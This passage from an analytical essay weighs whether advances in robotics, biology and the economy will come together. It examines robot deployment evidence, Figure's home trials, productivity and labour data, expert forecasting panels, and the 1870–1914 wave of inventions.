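| Early research | Assembling furniture; cooking simple meals | |
| Significant limits in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a computer; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish | |
| Validated in the laboratory | Sorting packages; folding laundry; tidying a bedroom | |
| Pilot deployment | | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
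| Production deployment | Picking and placing mixed items | Inspecting things underwater |

All three navigation tasks have at least reached pilot deployment, but only one of the 11 handling tasks has. Navigation requires less precision. A robot crossing a room can be 10 centimetres off course without doing any harm, but one reaching for a glass can't. A navigating robot also doesn't have to judge how hard to press, and what it learns in simulation carries over better to the real world. Caterpillar and Komatsu already have thousands of driverless trucks working in mines.

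Driverless taxis are the most familiar example. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, reported in February 2026 that it was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. It gave about 15 million rides in 2025, roughly three times as many as the year before. This rapid growth came after some 17 years of development.

Robots handle objects best in spaces designed around them. Amazon's Vulcan arm picks and stows a wide variety of goods at close to human speed, but it works in an area without people and signals for help when it gets stuck. Robots from the company DYNA folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99 per cent of the towels were acceptable. Household laundry is more varied. Robots from the company Physical Intelligence succeed with T-shirts and shorts 95 per cent of the time, but only 75 per cent of the time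 with harder items such as jeans.

Most of these robots take three to ten times as long as a person. Long working hours only partly make up for this, contrary to what Epoch AI argues. A robot that works 20 hours a day works the equivalent of two and a half eight-hour shifts, so if it takes three times as long over each task, it does less in a day than one worker. Slowness matters less in a home, where the robot can fold clothes while the owner is out.

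### Why handling is hard

A human hand has about two dozen independent movements and roughly 17,000 touch sensors, according to *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026). Some robot hands have up to 27 independent movements, and some robotic fingertips have thousands of sensors. But no robot hand yet matches the human hand's combination of flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability, and the tiny sensors wear out under heavy use. The software also has to control all those joints while a shirt sags or a bolt sticks.

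Small failure rates add up over a long task. Suppose a chore has 20 steps and the robot can't recover from a mistake. If each step succeeds 95 per cent of the time, the whole chore succeeds only 36 per cent of the time. That rises to 82 per cent if each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, and to 98 per cent at 99.9 per cent. A robot can therefore look competent in a short video and still be useless for housework. Newman adds that a company may be showing the one success in 100 attempts.

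Transfer may be a bigger obstacle than dexterity, since a robot that has learned a task in one kitchen may fail in another. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) called transfer the biggest challenge in robotics, because every home has different objects in different places. Robots usually learn a task from demonstrations, in which a person operates the robot by remote control while it records its camera images and joint movements. A model then learns to produce suitable movements from the images.

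More varied demonstrations should help, but they are expensive. Companies train language models on trillions of words and word fragments from text that people had already written, whereas the largest robot datasets hold about a million recorded attempts at tasks, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026). If each attempt lasted 30 seconds, the recordings would total about 8,300 hours, roughly what four people work in a year. Simulated practice is cheaper, but simulators often misrepresent how real objects behave.

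Robots could also learn from recordings of people doing ordinary things. The robot company Figure set out to do this in *Project Go-Big*, a partnership with the property company Brookfield, which owns over 100,000 homes.

### Thirty unfamiliar homes

In September 2026, Figure tested how much such recordings help. Adcock (2026), who runs the company, announced that it had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in robots with no new training. The robots had to tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels. 凤凰网's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reported that they completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56 per cent.

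The marking was strict. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, reports that a robot tidying the living room had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass, and that a single safety intervention by a person counted as a failure. But the robots had already practised these three chores in other places, so only the homes and the objects were new.

For comparison, Figure tested a model with the same design and practice at the chores, but without the earlier training on human behaviour, and it succeeded in only 9 per cent of trials. This result bears on a long dispute over whether more data will solve the problem. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics considers that idea "fundamentally flawed". The AI researcher Yann LeCun also argues that the methods that worked for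 language don't work for robots.

Figure's comparison is good evidence against the strongest version of that view, since the two models differed only in the extra training. Figure also found that success rose predictably as it added data. It says it now collects about 35 minutes of human activity every second, or 50,000 hours a day, which is about six times the estimate above for a million robot recordings. Human recordings are less useful per hour than robot recordings, because they don't include the commands a robot must send to its motors.

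The result still comes from a company testing its own product on three chores it chose. At a 56 per cent success rate, a robot asked to do all three would complete them less than one time in five. To reach the 99 per cent that warehouses expect, Figure would have to cut failures from 44 in 100 to one, and nobody knows whether more data can do that.

### Humanoids at work

A few humanoids already do factory work. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese battery maker CATL uses them to plug connectors into battery packs, and that the company claims they work at human speed with 99 per cent reliability. The work is impressive because the cables are floppy, but it is a single job in a place built for it.

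Agility Robotics went public in November and has had to disclose its prices. Black (2026), in *These humanoid robots will bring clarity to all the hype*, reports that Agility's customers have contracted for 1,000 robots at $100,000 a year each for three years. The fees come to $300,000 per robot, which would cover the $125,000 of materials in each of the previous robots, though Black sees a mismatch between the annual fee and the materials cost. Agility also has to pay for assembly, repairs and research.

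The purchase is harder to justify for the customer. A robot working at a third of human speed for 20 hours a day, all year, would do about 2,400 hours of human work. At $100,000, that is about $41 an hour, more than the $30 wage in Binder's payback calculation. The robot would need to reach nearly half of human speed to compete with that wage. Customers will find out whether it does only after deliveries start in the first half of 2027.

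Other large deployments are also only planned. *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026) describes a four-year warehouse programme that depends on successful trials. Tesla has begun making its Optimus robot in California, and *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that customers could receive the first ones in 2027.

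Physical Intelligence now lets other companies adapt its models to their own robots. Examples in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) include a wheel loader in Utah that fills a dump truck with nobody in the cab. Customers still have to collect demonstrations and retrain the model for each job, so this does not cross the modest threshold for robotics. But one small company got a useful result in four days, and if retraining becomes that quick everywhere, the threshold will matter less.

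### Growth, productivity and pay

*Productivity and Costs* (2026), from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, gives the latest official US figures on productivity, meaning output per hour worked. The figures cover businesses outside farming, which produce roughly three-quarters of GDP.

| | July to September 2026, at an annual rate | Change over the year |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 4.9% | 2.6% |
| Hours worked | 0.0% | 0.2% |
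| Productivity | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| Hourly pay and benefits, after inflation | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Productivity in manufacturing | −0.5% | −0.1% |

Output rose by about 1.2 per cent in the quarter, and the 4.9 per cent figure is the growth that would result if that pace continued for a year. One good quarter does not show that growth has reached the modest threshold. Quarterly figures are also unreliable, and the bureau's first estimate of productivity growth for the same quarter was only 3.6 per cent. Growth over the year is a better guide, and at 2.6 per cent it is ordinary.

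Productivity has grown by 2.3 per cent a year since the end of 2019, faster than the 1.5 per cent of the previous 12 years but almost exactly the average since 1947. AI may have contributed to the recovery, though about half of the period came before ChatGPT's release. In factories, where better robots should have their first large effect, productivity has grown by only 0.3 per cent a year since 2019.

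The clearest hint of restructuring is the way income is divided between workers and companies. Workers received 52.7 per cent of output as pay and benefits, the lowest share since records began in 1947, while non-financial companies' profits per unit of output rose by 18.7 per cent in a year. Forecasters of automation expect this pattern, but the workers' share began falling around 2000, long before AI could do office work, so the record low alone doesn't show that AI is responsible.

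US employment has not collapsed. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, though economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) adds that revisions removed 78,000 jobs from the September and October figures. The margin of error on a monthly change is more than 100,000, so employment may have grown modestly in November. Unemployment fell to 4 per cent, but it would normally rise if AI were putting large numbers of people out of work. Flat employment with few people looking for jobs suggests instead that the supply of workers has almost stopped growing.

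### Young workers in exposed jobs

National totals could hide changes in particular occupations. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied payroll records for millions of American workers and ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do. From late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13 per cent relative to people of the same age in less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the exposed occupations held steady or grew.

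The 13 per cent fall is relative to employment in less exposed occupations, so it does not mean that 13 per cent of the jobs disappeared. If employment in those occupations grew by 5 per cent, for example, employment in the exposed ones fell by about 9 per cent.

AI is not the only possible cause. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just before the decline began, and many technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen controlled for anything that affected all of a company's staff equally, and they still found the decline when they excluded technology companies. But a company short of money might well stop hiring junior programmers before junior technicians, and their method can't fully rule that out. They also found that employment fell mainly where AI replaces tasks, not where it assists people, which is harder to explain by interest rates.

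Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard looked for the cause more directly in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations about their use of chatbots, then matched the answers to official records of pay and hours. If chatbots were changing the labour market, pay or hours should have changed among workers who used them or whose employers encouraged them to. They found no effect on either and could rule out average effects larger than 1 per cent. Users reported saving only about 3 per cent of their working time.

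The two results are compatible. If people aged 22 to 25 made up 8 per cent of a workforce, losing 13 per cent of them would reduce the total by about 1 per cent. Danish employers may also have reacted more slowly than American ones. Both studies use data from before AI systems could finish a day's programming work, so they are evidence about chatbots that assist people and can't show how employers will respond to the agents of 2026.

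### Investment

Spending on AI is already large enough to affect national figures. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026) puts planned capital spending for the year at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. The total is up to $740 billion, compared with the roughly $410 billion that Tom's Hardware counted for 2025.

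The increase of $330 billion is about 1 per cent of American GDP, but it adds less than a percentage point to American growth because much of it pays for imported chips or for buildings abroad. Some of the growth in output still probably comes from building data centres rather than from using AI, so that growth does not prove that AI has made the economy more productive.

Investors became more doubtful in the autumn. The Nasdaq Composite, a share index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5 per cent on 5 November and closed about 12 per cent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending and whether the new Congress would slow construction. These worries matter to a joint forecast, even though none is about whether AI works, because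 cheap capital has paid for the chips and would have to pay for the robot factories too.

### Is there any coupling yet?

AI methods are improving robots. Besides Figure's test, Epoch AI cites a comparison by the Toyota Research Institute, which ran 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. On nearly every task, a model with broad earlier training did as well as or better than models trained for a single task. Language models also help with planning, and Figure has connected OpenAI's models to its robots to keep track of long chores. Elon Musk says the chatbot Grok will direct Tesla's robots, but so far this is only a plan.

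It is less clear that better chatbots lead to better robots. Figure built its previous model on an existing one that had learned from images and text, but trained its new model from scratch on human behaviour. The new model used the same general approach as language models, and a great deal of computing power, but none of their knowledge. Robotics and language AI may be advancing because of a common cause, in which case a leap in AI's mathematical ability would not make robots better at housework.

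The evidence that robots can help to build robots is much weaker. Physical Intelligence shows a two-armed robot made by the company Almond smoothing the rough edges of small parts for robots like itself, which is one of many steps in making a robot. Almond aims to make a robot that builds itself, but nobody has reported that using robots to make robots has measurably reduced the cost or time required.

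Automated laboratories provide the best measurement of a link to biology. OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks reported in February 2026 that GPT-5 had cut the cost of making a protein by 40 per cent compared with the best previous method. Over six rounds, GPT-5 proposed mixtures of ingredients, machines prepared and tested them, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next round. The 36,000 experiments involved only one protein, and people still had to prepare and load the materials. The machines were ordinary laboratory equipment, so the result supports Amodei's view that AI can speed up biology without better robots, but it is not evidence that progress in robotics speeds up biology.

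Running experiments quickly is of little use if the results are misinterpreted. In 2023, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that their robotic A-Lab had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Outside chemists reanalysed the measurements and concluded that it had made none, partly because the automated analysis had misidentified the products. Investors are still funding larger robotic laboratories. Periodic Labs, founded by former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers, raised $300 million in 2025 to build laboratories where robots test hypotheses generated by AI.

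The last possible link is that income from AI pays for robots and medical research. So far, most of the money has come from investors or from older businesses such as advertising and online shopping. Alphabet and Meta are spending more cash than they bring in, largely on data centres. In robotics, Figure has committed $3.5 billion to computing power for its models. Physical Intelligence was seeking at least $1 billion at a valuation of about $20 billion, according to Dina (2026), *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*. Such companies depend on investors' expectations of AI, and a longer fall in technology shares could cut off their funding well before any income from AI replaced it.

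## What expert surveys and forecasting panels say

Expert panels expect much less change than the heads of AI companies do, even when asked to assume that AI will advance very quickly. Most panelists have less at stake than Amodei, Altman or Hassabis, and no single person's view can decide the result. But the main surveys combine research, software and robots in the same scenarios, so they provide little evidence on whether biology, robotics and the economy would change together.

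### Who answered

Many of the recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts made up of computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

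Not every LEAP panelist answers every survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports responses from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Policy researchers were the largest group of experts, at 97, and there was no separate group of biologists, doctors or demographers. LEAP's forecasts about lifespan therefore come mostly from people who study AI or the economy.

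The most detailed study of the economy is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026). They paid experts $100 an hour to complete a survey that took eight hours on average. Of the 4,866 experts they contacted, 147 finished it, or about 3 per cent. After screening, they kept 69 economists and 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes. Thirty-eight superforecasters and 401 members of the public also took part.

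The economists who answered were younger and more often European than those invited, so Karger and colleagues weighted the answers by experience and region, which made little difference to the results. This weighting can't correct for a more likely bias, which is that people already interested in AI are more willing to spend a whole day answering questions about it. The economists also answered between October 2025 and February 2026, before most of AI's successes in mathematics.

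### Three scenarios for 2030

Karger and colleagues described three scenarios for what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030, and asked for the probability that a panel of experts would judge each one the best overall match to reality. The scenarios cover research, problem-solving, creativity, agency (acting independently) and robotics. An ability counts only if AI can do the work as cheaply and reliably as a person, whether or not many people use it. The table gives some examples and the average probabilities.

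| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | Automated laboratories rapidly improve solar cells | Cuts years of research to months or even days |
| Programming | Does half of the freelance jobs that take a person one day | Does nearly all of the jobs that take five days | Outperforms every freelance software engineer |
| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Do the dishes as fast as people; driverless taxis go anywhere a person can drive | Help in any home or factory in the world |
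| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| Public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

Economists gave moderate or rapid progress a 61.4 per cent probability. More than three-quarters of that probability went to the moderate scenario, in which robots can wash dishes but can't yet work in any factory. Only the rapid scenario includes AI similar to what most joint forecasts depend on.

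By late 2026, AI progress no longer fitted neatly into any one scenario. AI had gone well beyond writing literature reviews to proving famous conjectures, while Figure's robots still failed 44 per cent of chores in unfamiliar homes. Karger and colleagues anticipated such unevenness and told respondents to choose the best match on balance. This lets respondents answer the question, but a panel could call 2030 "rapid" because of progress in software and research alone.

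### Growth and work

Karger and colleagues asked respondents to forecast average growth in American GDP over two five-year periods, first without assuming any scenario and then under each of the three scenarios. The table gives the median forecasts with no scenario assumed and under rapid progress, along with those for the participation rate in 2050. This rate, the share of adults working or looking for work, is now about 62 per cent.

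| Group | Growth 2025–2029 | Growth 2045–2049 | Growth 2025–2029 if rapid | Growth 2045–2049 if rapid | Participation in 2050 if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 57.7% |

The AI experts' 5.3 per cent exceeds the modest threshold for economic restructuring, which is growth of 4 to 5 per cent a year. The economists' 3.5 per cent is below both that threshold and the 4.06 per cent that the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973. Every group's median is far below the radical threshold of 41 per cent.

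However, neither period covers the decade that matters most to a joint forecast. Most of 2025–2029 would be over before AI reached the level in the rapid scenario, and 2045–2049 starts about 15 years later. Growth could surge in the 2030s and fall back by 2045 without contradicting any of these answers. But the economists' written explanations give little sign that they expected such a surge. They mostly cited electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. Some also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

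Economists were much less certain about the rapid scenario than the medians suggest. The typical economist gave a range of 1 to 7 per cent for growth in 2045–2049, with a one-in-ten chance of a lower result and a one-in-ten chance of a higher one. Karger and colleagues also pooled everyone's probabilities, so the combined forecast reflects disagreement between economists as well as each one's own doubts. It gives a one-in-ten chance of growth above 8.4 per cent and about a one-in-seven chance of participation below 45 per cent, which would mean that tens of millions of people had left the workforce.

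AI accounts for only part of the median forecast fall in participation, from 62 to 55 per cent. Economists expected the rate to drop to 59.2 per cent even if AI progressed slowly, largely because the population is ageing. The remaining 4.2 points amount to about 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round down to 10 million.

Under rapid progress, economists also expected workers' share of output to fall from about 55 per cent to 45 per cent by 2050, and AI experts expected it to fall to 40 per cent. Economists thought the richest tenth of households would own 80 per cent of all wealth, up from 71 per cent. These large changes in who receives the income might count as restructuring even if growth stayed at 3.5 per cent, but they would take about 25 years.

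Some of the economists' answers are hard to reconcile with the scenario. In it, AI outperforms all customer service agents, paralegals and clerical workers by 2030 at no greater cost, yet the economists expected office and analytical jobs to make up about the same share of the workforce in 2050 as now, around 20 per cent. Their forecasts of which occupations would grow by 2030 were also unrelated to how much of the work AI could do. They may have expected companies to adopt AI very slowly. They may also have found the scenario so unlikely that they stayed close to their ordinary forecasts, in which case the 3.5 per cent figure is a poor guide to what they would predict if such AI existed.

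### Lifespan and disease

In summer 2026, LEAP asked experts how AI progress by 2030 would affect health. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected American life expectancy, now 79, to reach 95 in 2100 if progress was rapid and 85 if it was slow.

The median expert, imagining AI that could do years of research in days, forecast that life expectancy would rise by 16 years over 77 years. That is only slightly faster than in the previous 77 years, from 1946 to 2023, when American life expectancy rose by about 13 years. By the rule of thumb that halving death rates adds eight years, a 16-year gain would still require cutting them by about three-quarters.

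Some of the gain would not be enhancement, since a few respondents noted that Americans could gain several years of life expectancy by catching up with Monaco and San Marino. A forecast for 2100 also gives little information about the modest threshold for biology, which is a trial showing that a treatment slows ageing. Such a trial could succeed in 2035 and take decades to affect national life expectancy.

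The same experts expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 under rapid progress, compared with 1.65 million under slow progress and about 2.5 million in 2023. Many doubted that new drugs would make much difference in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep the death toll high. This seems right, since doctors can already treat all three diseases. Others replied that AI might reduce poverty, which would save lives without any medical discovery.

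The median expert forecast 5 per cent growth in advanced economies in 2050 if progress was rapid, more than double the recent rate, and gave a one-in-ten chance of at least 10 per cent. The forecast for developing economies was close to 6 per cent, roughly their growth rate in the 2000s. Some respondents thought that AI and robots would bring factories back to rich countries, removing the manufacturing jobs through which poorer countries have usually grown. Amodei hoped instead that poor countries would grow fast enough to pass today's rich ones.

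LEAP's 5 per cent is higher than the economists' 3.5 per cent but close to the 5.3 per cent from AI experts in the Karger study. The mix of respondents probably explains part of the difference. LEAP's question also came several months later and covered all advanced economies rather than the United States alone.

### Panels and company leaders

LEAP's median date for AGI, if it arrives this century, is 2050. LEAP defines AGI as an AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as a person doing the same work. This cost test is looser than Binder's, because an AI that cost four times as much as a person would pass even though few employers would buy it.

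The Forecasting Research Institute also reports a one-in-four chance of AGI by 2039, again assuming AGI arrives this century. Allowing for the one-in-five chance that it doesn't, the overall chance is about 20 per cent by 2039 and somewhat lower by the end of 2036.

| Subject | Company leaders | Panels, no scenario assumed | Panels, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of the AI | Amodei: perhaps 2027–2028. Hassabis: 2030–2035 | LEAP: about 20% by 2039 | Assumed by 2030 |
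| Growth | Amodei: perhaps 10–20% a year | Economists: 2.5% in 2045–2049 | Economists: 3.5%. AI experts: 5.3% |
| Unemployment | Amodei in 2025: perhaps 10–20% within five years | Economists: 5% in 2030 | Economists: 6% in 2030 |
| Disease | Hassabis: perhaps all cured by about 2035 | | LEAP: 500,000 deaths from three infections in 2050 |
| Length of life | Amodei: perhaps 150, within 5–10 years of powerful AI | | LEAP: life expectancy of 95 in 2100 |

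The leaders' forecasts differ from those in the middle column on both when the AI will arrive and what it will do. The right-hand column largely removes the disagreement about timing by assuming the rapid progress by 2030 that the leaders expect, but the gap remains very large. An economy growing at 3.5 per cent a year doubles in 20 years, while one growing at 15 per cent, the middle of Amodei's range, doubles in five.

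The panels' dates for AI itself may well be too late. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a new model soon matched the score on hard programming problems that the median expert had expected for 2030. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that company leaders had been only a little too optimistic over 18 months. But these results concern what AI can do, so they can't show whether the panels are also wrong about how much a given AI would change growth or lifespans.

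### Do experts disagree about AI or about economics?

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. On that view, economists who forecast 2 per cent growth and those who forecast 20 per cent would largely agree if they pictured the same AI. Karger and colleagues tested this and concluded instead that experts differ mainly over what very capable AI would do to the economy.

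Their method uses the fact that an overall forecast is a weighted average:

m = p × r + (1 − p) × s

Here p is the probability someone assigns to rapid AI progress, r is the growth they expect if it happens, s is the growth they expect otherwise, and m is their overall growth forecast. Respondents gave p, along with low, middle and high estimates of growth, both overall and under rapid progress. Karger and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each set of estimates to infer what each person's answers implied about growth under slow and moderate progress. They could then separate disagreement over p from disagreement over growth at a given level of AI.

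An example with invented growth rates shows why the probability of rapid progress might matter so little. The middle half of economists put that probability between 6.7 and 20 per cent. If they all expected growth of 3.5 per cent with rapid progress and 2.4 per cent without it, moving from the bottom to the top of that range would raise the overall forecast by only 0.15 percentage points. If instead two economists both put the probability at 14 per cent, but one expected growth of 3.5 per cent under rapid progress and the other expected 10 per cent, their overall forecasts would differ by 0.9 percentage points.

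The same arithmetic limits how far the finding applies. Among people who all expected 30 per cent growth under rapid progress, raising the probability of rapid progress from 6.7 to 20 per cent would change the overall forecast by 3.7 points, and the speed of AI would matter a great deal. Karger and colleagues surveyed few people with such views, so their result describes disagreement among mostly cautious economists better than it describes the dispute between those economists and Amodei.

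Another difficulty is that the rapid scenario describes AI in 2030, but the long-term forecasts are for 2050. One respondent might imagine AI that hardly improves after 2030, while another might imagine two more decades of rapid progress and billions of robots. Their growth forecasts would differ because they pictured different AI, but the method would count this as disagreement about economics. Cunningham could therefore be closer to right than the result suggests.

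Some answers were also inconsistent. Depending on the question, 11 to 21 per cent of economists' forecasts could not be split into sensible forecasts for rapid and non-rapid progress, because the overall range was too narrow for the probability they gave to rapid progress. But the written explanations support the main finding. Economists justified their numbers mostly with past growth rates, slow adoption, demographics and policy, whatever level of AI the question assumed.

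### What the bundled scenarios hide

Readers can't tell from a forecaster's probability for the rapid scenario whether that forecaster expects the fields to advance together. Suppose that research, software and robotics each either advance quickly or don't, and that a panel calls the result rapid if at least two of them do. One forecaster might think the three always move together and give them a 14 per cent chance of all advancing quickly, while another thinks they are independent and gives each a 23.5 per cent chance. Both would give the rapid scenario a 14 per cent chance, but the second would put the chance of all three advancing quickly at only 1.3 per cent.

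The conditional forecasts have a similar problem. The median LEAP expert expects 5 per cent growth in a world with both automated researchers and capable robots. An expert could give that answer whether they agree with Binder that growth depends on robots or think automated research alone would be enough. To distinguish these views, a survey would also have to ask about growth in a world with automated researchers but without capable robots.

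LEAP covers robotics, economic effects, and health and wealth in separate waves. Researchers could check whether the people who forecast an early arrival of capable robots also forecast long lives. That still would not show whether the events themselves are correlated, which a joint forecast requires, because an optimist may give high numbers for everything while believing that each field advances for its own reasons.

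Murphy and colleagues divided the variation in LEAP's forecasts into each expert's own uncertainty and the differences between experts, and found that each accounted for about half. A typical expert's range is therefore considerably narrower than the range of views across the panel, so a reader who relied on one expert would underestimate the uncertainty.

### A vote share reported as a probability

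When the Forecasting Research Institute first published LEAP's scenario results in November 2025, it wrongly reported that the average expert gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23 per cent chance. The survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario in December 2030 as the closest match to reality.

An expert who predicts that "rapid" will get 23 per cent of the panel's votes could put its chance of winning anywhere from zero to almost 70 per cent, and the prediction alone can't show where in that range the expert's probability lies. The chance is zero if the expert is certain that 23 per cent of panellists will choose "rapid" and the rest will choose "moderate". It is almost 70 per cent if the expert expects "rapid" either to win narrowly in a three-way split, with just over a third of the votes, or to get none, because the average share would then be 23 per cent.

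The original wording also implied that everything in the scenario would come true, but panellists would only be choosing the closest of three descriptions. Readers on an online forum pointed out both problems, and the institute corrected its text that month. The mistaken version had already spread, and in December the blogger Wladawsky-Berger (2025) still described the result as a 23 per cent chance. LEAP's forecasts of growth and life expectancy don't depend on this number, because they assume a given level of AI progress.

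Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected that a later LEAP blog post on when AI would beat superforecasters left out important qualifications from the full report. Good Judgment is the company behind the superforecasters, so it has a commercial reason to dispute claims that AI will soon replace them. Still, it is worth checking the wording of the question before quoting a LEAP result.

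### Tasks, jobs and the size of the change

Similar questions can produce very different answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, gives a median date of 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation.

This gap makes little logical sense. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every job, and the date for jobs should be no later than the date for tasks. The word "occupation" may have made respondents think of particular jobs, such as nurse or judge, that they could not imagine a machine doing. They may also have thought about adoption, although both questions were about what machines could do. Headlines based on the same survey could therefore give dates 69 years apart.

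In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. On average, they gave a 35 per cent chance to the top two levels, at which AI would be as important as agriculture or the rise of humans. Yet their answers to the survey's AGI question implied only about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 35 per cent is an average and the 20 per cent comes from medians, and AI could perhaps be that important without meeting the definition of AGI. But people may also give higher probabilities when they are asked for an impression of AI's importance than when they are asked whether it will pass a specific test.

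The AI researchers gave an 80 per cent chance that technological progress would be ten times faster within 30 years of human-level AI, which is the survey answer closest to the argument for a common cause. Economists roughly measure technological progress by total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and machinery. It now grows by about 1 per cent a year. The economists in Karger and colleagues' study expected that under rapid AI progress it would grow by 2.5 per cent a year in 2045–2049, two and a half times as fast as now. In that scenario, AI would have been able to do years of research in months for about 15 years by then.

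The two forecasts could both be right, since an invention adds nothing to productivity until companies use it, and some inventions, such as a drug that lengthens retirement, might never add much. A joint forecast needs both AI researchers, who can better judge how quickly discoveries could come, and economists, who know more about how slowly companies adopt them. Neither group has special knowledge of whether a treatment could slow ageing.

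## Past periods when several technologies changed together

Economists who expect AI to raise growth slowly often compare it with electricity and cars. Both date from 1870 to 1914, the best-known period of change in several fields at once, when inventors and scientists produced electric power, the petrol engine, synthetic fertiliser and proof that microbes cause disease. Machines, health and the economy all changed radically afterwards. A similar joint transformation has therefore happened before, but it took more than half a century.

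### Four inventions and their spread

The table gives dates for the United States, which adopted most new technologies early.

| | Early milestone | Widespread American use | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric power | Edison opens his first power stations, 1882 | About half of homes, 1925 | 43 |
| Petrol engine | Benz builds a car, 1885 | Most families own a car, late 1920s | About 43 |
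| Synthetic fertiliser | First large ammonia factory opens in Germany, 1913 | 1950s | About 40 |
| Germ theory | Koch identifies the tuberculosis bacterium, 1882 | Most large cities treat their water, about 1920 | About 40 |

The economist Robert Gordon argued in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that these inventions changed ordinary life more than any before or since, and that many of the changes, such as a city first getting clean running water, could happen only once. By Gordon's figures, American output per hour grew fastest after the inventions, at 2.8 per cent a year from 1920 to 1970, compared with 1.8 per cent from 1870 to 1920 and 1.6 per cent from 1970 to 2014.

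Vaclav Smil made a similar case in *Creating the Twentieth Century* (2005), which covers 1867 to 1914, a period he calls the "Age of Synergy". He argues that engineers of the time applied science systematically, improved new machines within a few years and combined them. Power stations still use steam turbines, and factories still make ammonia by the process Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch developed before the First World War.

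Both authors show convincingly that the inventions mattered. Their claim that no other period compares is weaker because it depends partly on hindsight. Historians know which inventions of the 1880s people still use 140 years later, but nobody can know that yet about the inventions of the 2010s.

The effects were large even by the joint forecast's thresholds. American life expectancy at birth rose from about 47 years in 1900 to about 68 in 1950, which exceeds the radical threshold of a 20-year gain. But the gain took half a century, and much of it came from children surviving infections rather than from enhancement. Economic growth only just reached the modest threshold, even in the boom of the 1950s and 1960s.

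### What linked them

No single invention caused the other three. Electric power grew out of Michael Faraday's experiments in 1831, the petrol engine out of earlier engines that burned coal gas, and germ theory out of better microscopes and work on fermentation. They shared some broad causes, including cheap steel, precise machine tools, universities that trained chemists and engineers, and the first company laboratories. These made invention easier, but people still had to do the research, which powerful AI is supposed to do by itself.

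The fields also helped one another, and chemistry helped biology most directly. Koch used synthetic dyes to make bacteria visible under a microscope, and Paul Ehrlich's work with dyes led to a drug for syphilis in 1910. Cheap electricity let factories make chlorine from salt water, and in 1908 Jersey City began disinfecting its drinking water with a chlorine compound. Benz's car needed an electric spark to ignite its fuel, and electric motors later ran the factories that made cars.

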